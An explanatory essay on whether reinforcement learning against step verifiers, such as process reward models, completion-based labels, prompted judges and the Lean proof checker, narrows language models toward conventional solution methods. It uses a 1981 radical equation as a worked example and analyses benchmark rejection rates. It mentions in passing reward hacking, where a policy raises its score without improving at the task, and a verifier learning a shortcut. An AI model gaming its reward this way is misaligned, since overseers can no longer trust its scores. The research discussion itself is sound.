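# Does reinforcement learning against step verifiers narrow a model to conventional methods?

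## Step verifiers, outcome rewards and the narrowing argument

After training a large language model to predict text, many developers train it further by reinforcement learning to solve problems in mathematics, programming and science. The model writes solutions, a checker scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring solutions more likely. The checker can score only the final result or score each step of the reasoning. Supporters of step scoring value it because it favours reasoning that people can follow. One argument against it is that, because of this same preference, a model rewarded only for steps its checker recognises may drop other valid methods.

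### Training a model on its own solutions

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. Here the policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over the solutions it may write. A rollout is one solution sampled from the policy. Because sampling is random, rollouts for the same problem can differ in method (the main idea that makes a solution work) or only in wording.

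The simplest way to train on rollouts is to filter them. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) sampled 96 rollouts for each grade-school word problem, kept those with the correct final answer and fine-tuned the model on them. They repeated this for several rounds. They also tried a stepwise version, in which the model generated 96 candidates for each step, a trained scorer picked the best, and the solution continued from there.

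More recent systems compare rollouts with one another. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy samples a group of rollouts for one question and each rollout's reward counts only relative to the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in a rollout, and a negative one lowers it. With step scores, the algorithm normalises each step's score against all the step scores in the group. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the solution. A penalty with strength β discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference model, normally the model before reinforcement learning. The DeepSeekMath run used 64 rollouts per question and a β of 0.04.

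### What the two kinds of reward measure

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final result is correct. A program compares the answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its model R1-Zero this way. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the only other reward was for layout, such as putting the reasoning between the right tags.

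A step verifier is anything that scores individual reasoning steps, such as a person, a suitably prompted language model, a formal proof checker or a trained neural network. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts verifiers into symbolic, learned and hybrid ones. A trained network that scores each step is called a process reward model (PRM). Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built a well-known PRM at OpenAI, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, from about 800,000 human labels on the steps of solutions to competition problems. Their PRM takes the problem and the solution so far, and estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. The score for a whole solution is the product of these probabilities, so one doubtful step lowers it sharply. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the score drops to 0.13.

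Step scores are attractive because they locate the mistake. When a twelve-line solution ends in a wrong answer, an outcome reward does not show which line is wrong. Lightman and colleagues call this the credit-assignment problem and attribute much of their PRM's advantage to solving it.

Step verifiers and outcome rewards both make errors. A valid step is one that follows from what precedes it, whether or not a checker accepts it. A step verifier can give a valid step a low score (a false rejection) or an invalid step a high score (a false acceptance). An outcome reward gives credit for bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. Asked how many masks he needs for two days, the model correctly answered 12, but its reasoning included the statements that he "goes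 out 6 face masks every day" and that there are two days in a day.

Blog posts, including one by Stuhlmüller and Byun, had already distinguished between process and outcome before Uesato and colleagues ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison on a language task. They found similar final-answer error for a model trained to imitate human solutions (22.3%) and one trained on final answers alone (23.5%). Among correct answers, faulty reasoning was more common for the outcome-trained model (19.8% against 11.4%), though raters disagreed widely. Lightman and colleagues then reported that, with far more labels and harder problems, a process reward model (PRM) picked out correct solutions much more reliably than a scorer trained on outcomes.

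Later work was less favourable to step scoring. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to polynomial factors in the length of the task. *VeriGate* (2026) lists the weaknesses of PRMs as bias, poor calibration and exposure to reward hacking, where a policy raises its score without improving at the task.

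Lightman and colleagues did not train their solution-writing model with reinforcement learning. They used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, so their results are evidence about the scorer's quality, not about what happens to a policy that learns from it. The line between step verifiers and outcome rewards is also less sharp than their names suggest. Uesato and colleagues trained one scorer only on whether final answers were right, and its step-by-step predictions agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with the outcome labels it had learned from (77%). Such a scorer affects a policy as a step verifier would, although it was trained without human step labels. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may hold only in domains like mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

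### Measuring the spread of a policy

A common measurement in the debate is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A policy that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@100 of about 63%. Large values of k therefore reveal solutions the policy can produce but rarely does. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses the whole pass@k curve as a diagnostic. If training raises pass@1 while pass@k at large k stays flat or falls, training has mainly moved probability among solutions the model could already write.

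Policy entropy measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual formula, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token in the vocabulary. Using natural logarithms, four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. Entropy tends to fall during training because reinforcing successful rollouts concentrates the distribution. In one run in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training a search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring.

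Neither entropy nor pass@k measures how many methods a policy uses. Entropy can stay high because the policy words the same idea in many ways, and pass@k can stay high after a method has vanished if another method still solves the problem. Narrowing, in this argument, means that other valid methods become less probable relative to the most common one during training. For example, a policy has narrowed if it used its second most common method once for every 9 uses of its most common one before training and once for every 99 afterwards, regardless of its accuracy. Measuring this directly requires sorting solutions by their main idea, which takes more work than checking answers.

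### One equation, two methods

A problem printed in *DeepSeek-R1* shows what is at stake. It comes from the 1981 American High School Mathematics Examination, and Bogomolny, in *An Equation in Radicals*, calls it "rather nonstandard". For a > 1, find the sum of the real solutions of

√(a − √(a + x)) = x.

The right-hand side equals a square root, so x cannot be negative. Squaring once and rearranging gives √(a + x) = a − x². Squaring again gives

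x⁴ − 2ax² − x + a² − a = 0.

Conventionally, a solver reads this line with a as a given number and x as the unknown, which leaves a quartic, an equation of the fourth degree. The excerpt in *DeepSeek-R1* shows an intermediate version of R1-Zero reaching this quartic, then stopping and starting again from the original equation. A quartic is awkward to solve by hand unless the solver spots a factorisation. This one factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0, but the factors are hard to see. The quartic has no x³ term, so its four roots add up to zero, and a hurried solver might give 0 as the answer, but squaring has introduced false solutions. For a = 3, the roots are 1, −2 and (1 ± √13)/2, and only x = 1 satisfies the original equation.

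The less familiar method swaps the roles of the two letters. Although the equation is of the fourth degree in x, it is only of the second degree in a:

a² − (2x² + 1)a + x⁴ − x = 0.

The quadratic formula applies directly. The discriminant is (2x² + 1)² − 4(x⁴ − x), which simplifies to 4x² + 4x + 1, or (2x + 1)². Because this is a perfect square, the root sign disappears and two simple possibilities remain:

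a = x² + x + 1 or a = x² − x.

The case a = x² − x is impossible because it would make a − x² equal to −x, which is zero or negative since x is not negative. But a − x² equals √(a + x), which is positive. Art of Problem Solving's *1981 AHSME Problems/Problem 29* also rules out this case on the grounds that a must exceed x².

That leaves x² + x + 1 − a = 0, with roots (−1 ± √(4a − 3))/2. Since a > 1, the square root is greater than 1, so exactly one of these is positive. It does solve the original equation: a + x is then (x + 1)², so the inner root is x + 1, and a − (x + 1) is x². The sum of the real solutions is therefore this single number,

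(√(4a − 3) − 1)/2.

For a = 3 it gives 1, as it should.

Bogomolny and Art of Problem Solving both give the quadratic in a as an alternative solution, so it is not new. Here, "unfamiliar" means rare in the data or experience on which a verifier bases its judgement, so a step that mathematicians know well can still be unfamiliar to a particular verifier.

Suppose a step verifier has to score the line that switches to solving for a. The problem asks for x and treats a as known, so this looks like a detour. A verifier that checks for progress on x might mark the line as unhelpful. Lightman and colleagues did instruct their labellers to give a positive label only to steps that made progress towards the solution. This example is hypothetical, and a good verifier might equally well detect that the discriminant is about to simplify to a perfect square.

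Suppose the policy samples four rollouts. One factors the quartic, one solves for a, and two add up all four roots and answer 0. An outcome reward scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both one half, so each correct solution gets an advantage of +1, regardless of method, and each wrong one gets −1. If a step verifier marks down the switch to solving for a, that solution receives less credit than the one that factors the quartic, other scores being equal, even though every line of it is valid.

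### The argument and the reply to it

The narrowing argument generalises from cases of this kind. It has four premises:

1. Step verifiers reject some valid steps.
2. The false rejections fall more heavily on unfamiliar steps than on familiar ones.
3. Reinforcement learning turns rejections into lost probability, so that the policy writes the rejected steps less and less often and eventually stops sampling the methods that need them.
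4. The lost methods matter, because they would have solved problems that the surviving methods do not solve, or would have solved them better.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If the verifier wrongly rejected familiar and unfamiliar steps at the same rate, training would be noisier but would not favour conventional methods. If the β penalty or some other source of variety preserved rejected methods, a biased verifier would do limited harm. A policy that no longer produces the quadratic in *a* can still solve the 1981 problem by factoring, so losing a method matters only where no surviving method works or the surviving ones are much worse.

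The premises also need different evidence. Researchers can study a verifier's errors without training anything, by showing it several kinds of valid solutions. To learn how those errors affect a policy, they need training runs, preferably with an outcome-rewarded run for comparison.

People who favour step scoring do not deny that it selects among methods, so the dispute is over how much is lost by doing so. Uesato and colleagues say that process-based approaches may have the benefit of favouring steps that humans understand, and OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes the result as a chain of thought that humans endorse.

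An outcome reward, by contrast, gives the same score to any method that reaches the right answer, including one that no labeller foresaw. Uesato and colleagues warned that optimising for outcomes may produce strategies that are hard to understand, if those are the easiest way to a high score. DeepSeek took a more hopeful view and trained a model with outcome rewards, on the hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit exploration.

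An outcome reward does not depend on the method used, but it does not encourage unusual methods either. The reward can reinforce a method only after the policy has used that method to reach a correct answer. If the policy tries the quadratic in a on 1% of its attempts and always finishes it correctly, a group of 16 rollouts, the number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, contains an example about 15% of the time. A group of 64 contains one about 47% of the time. If no rollout solves a problem, the policy learns nothing from it under an answer-only reward. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes from its experiments that the outcome-based training of its time did not produce fundamentally new reasoning patterns, and that the trained models stayed within the bounds of their base models.

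Outcome rewards alone can also narrow a policy, because the correct method that is already most common supplies most of the successful rollouts. A fall in entropy during training with a step verifier is therefore not enough to show that the verifier caused it. The argument needs evidence that step scores remove valid methods that an outcome reward would have kept, given the same model and problems.

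## What counts as a good step, and where unfamiliarity enters the label

If a step verifier scores familiar steps higher, the bias most likely comes from its training labels. Those labels may come from people, from a model's attempts to finish the solution, or from a language model's judgement. A label that recorded only whether a step was valid would not put unfamiliar methods at a disadvantage, but most labels also reflect other properties.

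### Four properties of a step

Besides validity and familiarity, a label can reflect two other properties. A step is useful if it brings the solution closer to the answer, and easy to check if a reader can confirm it quickly without filling in missing work.

The 1981 equation, √(a − √(a + x)) = x, shows that a step can have some of these properties and lack others. Once a solver has reached the quartic in x, writing it out again is valid, easy to check and familiar, but useless. Stating that the quartic factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) is valid and useful, but a reader has to work out twelve products to confirm it. Rewriting the quartic as a quadratic in a is valid, useful and easy to check, since it only reorders terms, but it is less familiar. Adding up all four roots is a familiar move in questions about sums of solutions, but here it gives a wrong answer.

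A step's usefulness also depends on whether the solver knows how to continue from it, so a usefulness label can partly reflect the solver's familiarity with the method. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between a PRM, which should judge whether the current step is correct, and a value model, which predicts whether the solution will reach the right answer.

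### Human labels

Labellers for PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' collection of human labels, marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and any computations in it had to be easy to verify. A positive step met the same conditions and also made progress towards the solution. Every other step was negative.

The negative label can therefore also apply to a correct step, if its computation is hard to verify or the labeller finds it unreasonable. The paper's shorter summary of the scheme is more lenient and allows a neutral label for a poor but technically valid suggestion. The researchers could later count neutral steps as positive or negative, so a valid step that seemed to lead nowhere did not have to count as negative.

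OpenAI released the full instructions with the data, and they are more concrete. A step with the top rating should take a labeller no more than about 30 seconds to confirm. Labellers were to rate a step as bad if they needed pencil and paper to check it, on the grounds that the solution had not explained it well enough. If a step relied on a theorem they did not know, they could do a quick web search, but if the theorem was too obscure to find that way, the step was bad. This last rule penalises unfamiliarity directly, so two equally valid steps can receive different labels because one uses a better-known theorem.

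Other parts of the scheme discourage labellers from favouring conventional methods. The instructions allowed the top rating for a step in the wrong direction if a smart person might reasonably try it, because OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from failed attempts. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, since the researchers did not want to bias them towards one path. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking steps in answers to very hard mathematics problems, gave its annotators official solutions as references. Most of these annotators had advanced graduate education in mathematics. Experts can follow more methods than other labellers can, but an official solution gives them one particular route to compare everything with.

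The quadratic in a would probably be rated well under OpenAI's rules, because the rearrangement is easy to confirm and the discriminant simplifies to a perfect square within a line or two. The factorisation of the quartic, stated without explanation, takes pencil and paper to check. So a preference for easy checking can also count against the conventional method. The unfamiliar methods most at risk of a poor rating are those that depend on obscure results, or whose purpose becomes clear only several steps later.

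The way labellers were selected also affected the labels, though less obviously. Before the main phase, each candidate labelled 30 test questions on which the researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably count as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues admitted only candidates who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. They then included 10 to 20 further test problems in each round of labelling and removed people whose quality fell too far. These checks make labels more consistent, but whether they favour conventional steps depends on the researchers' own judgement. If the researchers failed to recognise an unusual method as valid, the screening favoured labellers who made the same mistake. Someone who misjudged every unusual step could still pass the 75% threshold if such steps were few.

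The choice of solutions to label probably mattered more. About 95% of the labels came from the main phase, which had ten rounds. In each round, Lightman and colleagues sampled several solutions per problem, ranked them with their current PRM and mostly showed labellers the highest-scoring solutions with wrong final answers. These "convincing wrong-answer" solutions are informative because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each, unless the automatic grading was wrong.

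This procedure is good at finding false acceptances but does little about false rejections. If the PRM gives a valid but unusual step a low score, the whole solution's score drops, and it is unlikely to reach a labeller who could correct the error. Only 13.2% of the solutions in the main phase ended in a correct answer, compared with 85.1% in the small first phase. Labellers therefore rarely saw an unusual method reach a correct answer, although 74.1% of the steps they labelled were correct.

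In smaller experiments, Lightman and colleagues estimated that a similar selection method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions. They measured this by how often the resulting PRM picked a correct solution out of 500. A PRM can do well on that measure while undervaluing a rare method if at least one conventional solution among the 500 is correct.

All the labelled solutions also came from a single model, so methods that this model rarely used are rare in PRM800K, however fair the labellers were. Lightman and colleagues report that the PRM regularly picked out correct solutions to problems that the solution-writing model solved only a few per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that the PRM could recognise unfamiliar methods, because a rare correct solution may still use a common method.

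### Labels from completions

Human labels are expensive, so many developers replace the labeller with a completer, a model that tries to finish the solution from a given step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define a good step by its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it, had the mathematics model LLemma-7B write eight continuations, and compared the final answers with the known one. Their hard rule labels the step good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, while their soft rule uses the share of continuations that do. They trained their PRM with the hard rule, on about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to competition problems.

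Such a label measures whether the completer can use the step. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a PRM trained on these labels estimates the completer's potential to reach the answer rather than whether the step is correct. Some training methods deliberately reward a step for raising a second model's chance of success.

Suppose the switch to solving for a is unfamiliar to the completer, and only 3% of its attempts from that step reach the correct answer. If the attempts are independent, all eight fail with probability 0.97⁸, or about 0.78, in which case the hard rule marks a valid step as bad. If the completer succeeds 60% of the time after a more familiar step, the probability that all eight fail is less than 0.001.

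| Completer's success rate after a valid step | Chance that the hard rule marks the step as bad (8 attempts) |
|---|---|
| 3% | 78% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 30% | 6% |
| 60% | 0.07% |

More attempts would reduce false rejections, but it takes 152 to bring the rate for the 3% step below 1%. Ding and colleagues note that eight attempts per step means 80 continuations for a ten-step solution. At 152 attempts per step, the same solution would need 1,520. Under the soft rule, more attempts do not help, because the labels settle at 0.03 for the unfamiliar step and 0.60 for the familiar one, although both are valid.

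One false rejection can also remove the labels of later steps. Once the solution has shown that the discriminant equals (2x + 1)², little hard work remains, so the completer may often succeed from that point. The later steps would then get good labels, which is evidence that the earlier switch was sound. But when Zhang and colleagues built training data in this way, they deleted every step after the first one with a bad label, because the validity of later steps hardly matters after a real error. If the bad label is wrong, this also deletes the evidence that the switch was sound.

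*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a faster procedure with a similar weakness. The procedure uses binary search to find the first error, starting in the middle of the solution. If every continuation from the midpoint fails, the search moves to the first half. A false rejection at the midpoint therefore keeps the search from checking the later steps that might have exposed it.

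Completers also make the opposite error. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) illustrates a case in which the completer repairs a flawed step and still reaches the correct answer, so the step counts as good. *Athena* (2025) relates both errors to the completer's strength: a weak completer often fails even after correct steps, while a strong one can succeed even after incorrect ones. A strong completer might also ignore an unfamiliar step. It could return to the original equation, factor the quartic and find the right answer, and the switch to solving for a would be labeled good even though it contributed nothing. The 3% in the example assumes that the completer continues with the method already used in the solution.

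Measurements confirm that these labels are noisy. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard completion labels from seven completers, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. Agreement ranged from 61% to 67%, and the largest completers did no better than the smallest. Some of the disagreement may come from the human labels, which also reflect how reasonable a step is and how easy it is to check.

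Ding and colleagues tested four completers on 3,400 human-annotated solutions, sampling each question 16 times to see how often the completer could solve it unaided. Completion labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated among questions the completer seldom solved. This is only indirect support for the second premise of the narrowing argument, that false rejections fall more heavily on unfamiliar steps, because the study measured how hard a question was for the completer, not how unfamiliar the method was. A completer may solve a question easily by the usual method and still be unable to continue a solution that uses another method.

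The available corrections mostly have the same limitation. For steps shortly before or at the first apparent error, Ding and colleagues divide the completer's success rate after the step by its success rate on the whole question, capped at 1. If the completer solves a question 5% of the time, and 3% of the time after a certain step, the label rises from 0.03 to 0.6, which is a sensible allowance for a hard question. But if the completer solves the question 50% of the time by factoring, and only 3% of the time after the switch to solving for *a*, the label is 0.06. The correction marks the unfamiliar step as bad because the question is easy by another route.

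Other developers discard doubtful labels. *Athena* keeps a label only if a weak and a strong completer agree on it, so it drops steps from which only the strong one can continue. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the completion labels and a prompted language model agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of their 860,000 samples. Discarding a valid step is less harmful than labelling it bad, but it leaves the PRM with fewer examples of steps that the completer cannot use, so those steps become even less familiar.

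Xie and colleagues instead replace a label with the PRM's own score when the two differ by more than a set threshold. This can remove scattered mistakes, because a PRM trained on many similar steps tends to score them close to their usual label. But if most examples of a method have wrongly low labels, the PRM will learn to score the method low, and its scores will agree with those labels.

### Judgements by language models

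A prompted language model can judge a step without finishing the solution. This should make it less likely than a completer to penalize unfamiliar methods, since following an argument is usually easier than continuing it. A model that would never try solving for *a* can still expand the discriminant and confirm that it is a perfect square.

Zhang and colleagues labelled the same 860,000 samples twice, once by completion and once by prompting a model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and trained a PRM on each set of labels. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions in which people marked the first error, if any. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions and on fully correct ones. The PRM trained on the prompted model's labels had an average F1 of 46.5, and the one trained on completion labels had 40.1. A third PRM, trained on about 264,000 samples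 from PRM800K, had 56.5.

The results differ between easy and hard problems, which the averages don't show. On grade-school problems, completion labels gave the better PRM (74.0 against 60.9). On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, they gave a much worse one (19.4 against 39.4), partly because it reported errors in 59% of the fully correct solutions. We would expect this pattern if completion labels are unreliable on problems that are too hard for the completer.

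A prompted judge learns which methods are common from its pretraining text and later training, and it may mark a method that is rare in both as a mistake. Verifiers trained without step labels can inherit this preference for common methods, because they too start from a language model's judgement.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM without step labels or final answers. For each possible position of the first error, they put a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the suspect step. They scored each position by the probability that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct assigned to those signs, then trained a PRM, adapted from the same model, to prefer the highest-scoring positions.

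As a simplified case, suppose a solution has three valid steps. The model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after the first and third steps, but only 0.3 after the second because that step is unfamiliar. The score for "no error" is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 0.24. The score for "first error at step two" is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. Training therefore pushes the PRM towards rejecting a valid step.

Gadetsky and colleagues reduce the noise in these judgements by scoring several solutions together, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. On Omni-MATH, another set of olympiad-level problems, this raised the model's F1 score to 39.8, from 26.6 when it judged each solution separately. The training signal still comes entirely from one model's judgements of plausibility, with no answer key to correct them when an odd-looking step turns out to work.

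*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) does use an answer key in its method, TIPS. The verifier reads a solution, then writes out its reasoning, a label for each step and a verdict on whether the whole solution is correct. Reinforcement learning rewards only a correct verdict, so the step labels receive no direct supervision. Training on 3,200 solutions raised the average ProcessBench score of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted to act as a judge, scored 79.4.

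This kind of training can counteract a verifier's bias towards familiar steps. A rollout that rejects the switch to solving for a, and so judges a correct solution wrong, gets no reward, while one that accepts the step and the solution does. But the training data must include correct solutions that use the unfamiliar method, and at least one of the verifier's rollouts must accept them, because a group of identical verdicts provides no training signal.

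The starting model therefore still matters. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way, its verdicts improved quickly, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. They suspect it learned a shortcut for predicting the outcome. A version first trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both tasks and remained stable.

Fan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the verifier's written reasoning must reveal about which steps are correct:

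information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning − entropy of the verdict's error rate − uncertainty about the outcome once the correctness of every step is known

If the outcome is initially a coin toss (1 bit of uncertainty), the verdict is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and knowing which steps are correct leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty, then the reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps. This bound applies to all the steps together and is averaged over the data, so a verifier that judges common steps well could satisfy it even if it judges rare ones badly.

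### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker checks only whether a proof is valid. In Lean, a widely used one, a person or model states a theorem and writes its proof in a programming language, and a small core program checks every inference against fixed logical rules. The core program isn't trained on examples, so a step's unfamiliarity can't affect the result. It accepts a complete proof that treats the 1981 equation as a quadratic in *a*, just as it accepts one that factors the quartic. It would also accept a valid proof by a method nobody had used before.

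Checking steps therefore need not penalise novelty. If a policy narrows while Lean supplies its only reward, the cause might be that training tends to reinforce whichever successful method the policy already uses most, as it also does with outcome rewards. The cause cannot be that Lean's core rejects valid inferences in unfamiliar methods.

In practice, conventional methods still have some advantage. People and models usually write Lean proofs with tactics, commands that construct part of a proof automatically. A tactic can fail on a true statement because its search is too limited, and a verifier that scores each command would then reject it. Tactics and proofs also draw on Lean's library of existing results, so a method the library doesn't cover may need pages of groundwork, while a well-covered one may take a few lines.

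The larger burden is formalising the problem and the argument, which takes care even for a short equation. Lean's main mathematical library defines the square root of a negative number as 0. With a = 1/2, x = 0 would therefore satisfy a direct translation of the 1981 equation, although the original expression has no real value there. The condition a > 1 happens to exclude this false solution. An informal argument based on symmetry or a diagram can take much longer to translate, and much reasoning outside mathematics and software has no agreed formal version.

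Validity also doesn't measure progress. Lean will accept any number of true statements that have nothing to do with the problem, and even a valid step that makes the proof impossible to finish. For example, to show that a number is at least 1, a solver may try to show that it is at least 2, which would be enough. If the number is 1.5, the reduction is valid but the new goal is false. A developer who wants to reward progress has to add another measure, such as a trained model's estimate of how close the proof is to completion. That estimate depends on the proofs the model was trained on, so it can reintroduce a preference for familiar methods even when Lean checks every step.

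## How often step verifiers reject valid alternative solutions

The narrowing argument's first premise is that step verifiers reject some valid steps. Researchers can test this by giving a verifier solutions known to be valid and counting the rejections. The second premise, that verifiers reject valid steps more often when the steps are unfamiliar, is harder to test because benchmarks seldom record which steps are unfamiliar to the verifier.

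### Alternative solutions to the same problem

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 6,216 solutions with 83,456 labelled steps. Most of the solutions contain errors that GPT-4o inserted into correct solutions from PRM800K. One part, Multi-Solution Consistency, has 165 error-free alternative solutions with an average of 14.1 steps, so a perfect verifier would accept every step.

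The 14 open PRMs in the study scored 95.3 on average. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's completion labels scored lowest, at 86.1, and Zhang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 99.7. A volunteer with a bachelor's degree or equivalent scored 96.2 on a sample of 50 solutions, below seven of the PRMs.

It is not obvious how to convert these scores into rejection rates. The column is labelled PRMScore, which elsewhere in the benchmark matches the average of two F1 scores, one for correct steps and one for wrong ones. Here there are no wrong steps to find, so a score near 100 can't be that average, and Song and colleagues don't say what they used instead. The likeliest candidates are plain accuracy and the F1 score for correct steps. If it is accuracy, a score of 95.3 means that the PRMs rejected 4.7% of the steps. If it is F1, they rejected more. Every step they accepted was in fact correct,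 so precision is 1 and

F1 = 2r / (1 + r),

where r is the share of steps accepted. An F1 of 0.953 gives an r of 0.91, or a rejection rate of about 9%.

Even a low rejection rate per step adds up over a long solution. If a verifier rejects each valid step independently with probability q, it rejects at least one of 14 valid steps with probability 1 − (1 − q)^14. In the table, the lower figure in each range assumes the score is accuracy, and the higher figure assumes it is F1.

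| Verifier | Score | Valid steps rejected | Chance of at least one rejection in 14 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 99.7 | 0.3–0.6% | 4–8% |
| Human volunteer | 96.2 | 3.8–7.3% | 42–65% |
| Average open PRM | 95.3 | 4.7–9.0% | 49–73% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 86.1 | 13.9–24.4% | 88–98% |

The last column is probably too high, because a verifier that wrongly rejects one step is likely to reject the next few as well, which would concentrate the rejections in fewer solutions. Still, the first premise clearly holds for most of these verifiers, though only barely for the best.

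The test mostly measures whether a verifier accepts another way of writing a solution, so it is less informative about unusual methods. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote the alternative solutions, and Song and colleagues removed unreasonable or incorrect ones. The one pair they print answers a question about the price of a pencil, given that three pencils and an eraser cost $1.24 and five pencils and an eraser cost $1.82. Both solutions use two equations and subtract one from the other. The alternative converts the prices to cents, explains more and checks the answer. The instructions to human checkers also counted two solutions as different if they merely contained different statements.

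The Qwen PRM may have had an advantage because models from the same family wrote its training solutions. But RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, from another group, scored 99.8 by accepting nearly everything. It caught only 13% of the wrong steps across the benchmark.

### Detours and repeated checks

A solver trying an unfamiliar method may make a mistake and have to go back. PRMBench has no category for solutions that correct themselves, but its results suggest that verifiers often reject their correct steps. The Math-Shepherd PRM rejected 48.5% of correct steps across the whole benchmark, where most correct steps belong to a solution with an inserted error. That is at least about twice its rate on the error-free alternatives. An earlier mistake may make later correct steps look wrong, although the two sets of solutions also differ in who wrote them.

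One printed example concerns the product

(1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8).

The solution reduces this to sin²(π/8) sin²(3π/8), then applies the formula for the sum of two sines. It includes a remark that this doesn't help, then returns to the product and reaches the correct value, 1/8. PRMBench labels all eight steps from the start of the detour to the answer as wrong. The detour contains a miscalculation, but the formula and its first application are correct. A verifier that accepted those valid but useless steps would score lower on the benchmark.

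In the same example, ReasonEval-7B, one of the open PRMs, wrongly rejected a very ordinary step. The step replaces cos 5π/8 with −cos 3π/8 and cos 7π/8 with −cos π/8. ReasonEval-7B scored it 20.5 out of 100, while GPT-4o gave it full marks. It is unlikely that ReasonEval-7B rejected the step because it was unfamiliar.

PRMBench also deliberately counts unnecessary steps as errors in 758 of its solutions, though Song and colleagues acknowledge that these steps do not affect correctness. In the printed example, the steps to be flagged are two correct re-checks of arithmetic. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B flagged only 3.5% of the redundant steps, while OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted to act as a judge on a smaller sample, flagged 41.5%. A higher score here means that a verifier rejects more valid steps, including a solver's checks of its own work.

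### Correct solutions to harder problems

ProcessBench gives a more direct measure for whole solutions, because a verifier passes a fully correct solution only if it reports no error anywhere. The following table shows the share of fully correct solutions in which PRMs trained on each of four sets of labels reported an error. The shares are calculated from the results of Zhang and colleagues.

| Source of training labels | Grade-school problems | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
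|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 4.7% | 9.9% | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| A prompted language model | 1.0% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Completions (Zhang and colleagues' data) | 8.8% | 28.1% | 58.7% | 45.6% |
| Completions (Math-Shepherd data) | 4.1% | 3.4% | 6.2% | 5.0% |

The PRM trained on human labels rejected about three times as many correct solutions at olympiad level as at grade-school level. Longer solutions could explain some of this gap, since each extra step gives the PRM another chance to err, but they could explain all of it only if the olympiad-level solutions had about three times as many steps. For length to explain the gap for the PRM trained on Zhang and colleagues' own completion labels, the OlympiadBench solutions would need nearly ten times as many steps as the grade-school ones, so something other than length must be involved. Completion labels are known to penalise steps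 from which the completer cannot continue, which fits this pattern.

The human-labelled PRM's training labels covered only problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, yet it accepted 86–87% of correct solutions in the two olympiad-level sets. If unfamiliarity alone usually led to rejection, it should have accepted far fewer.

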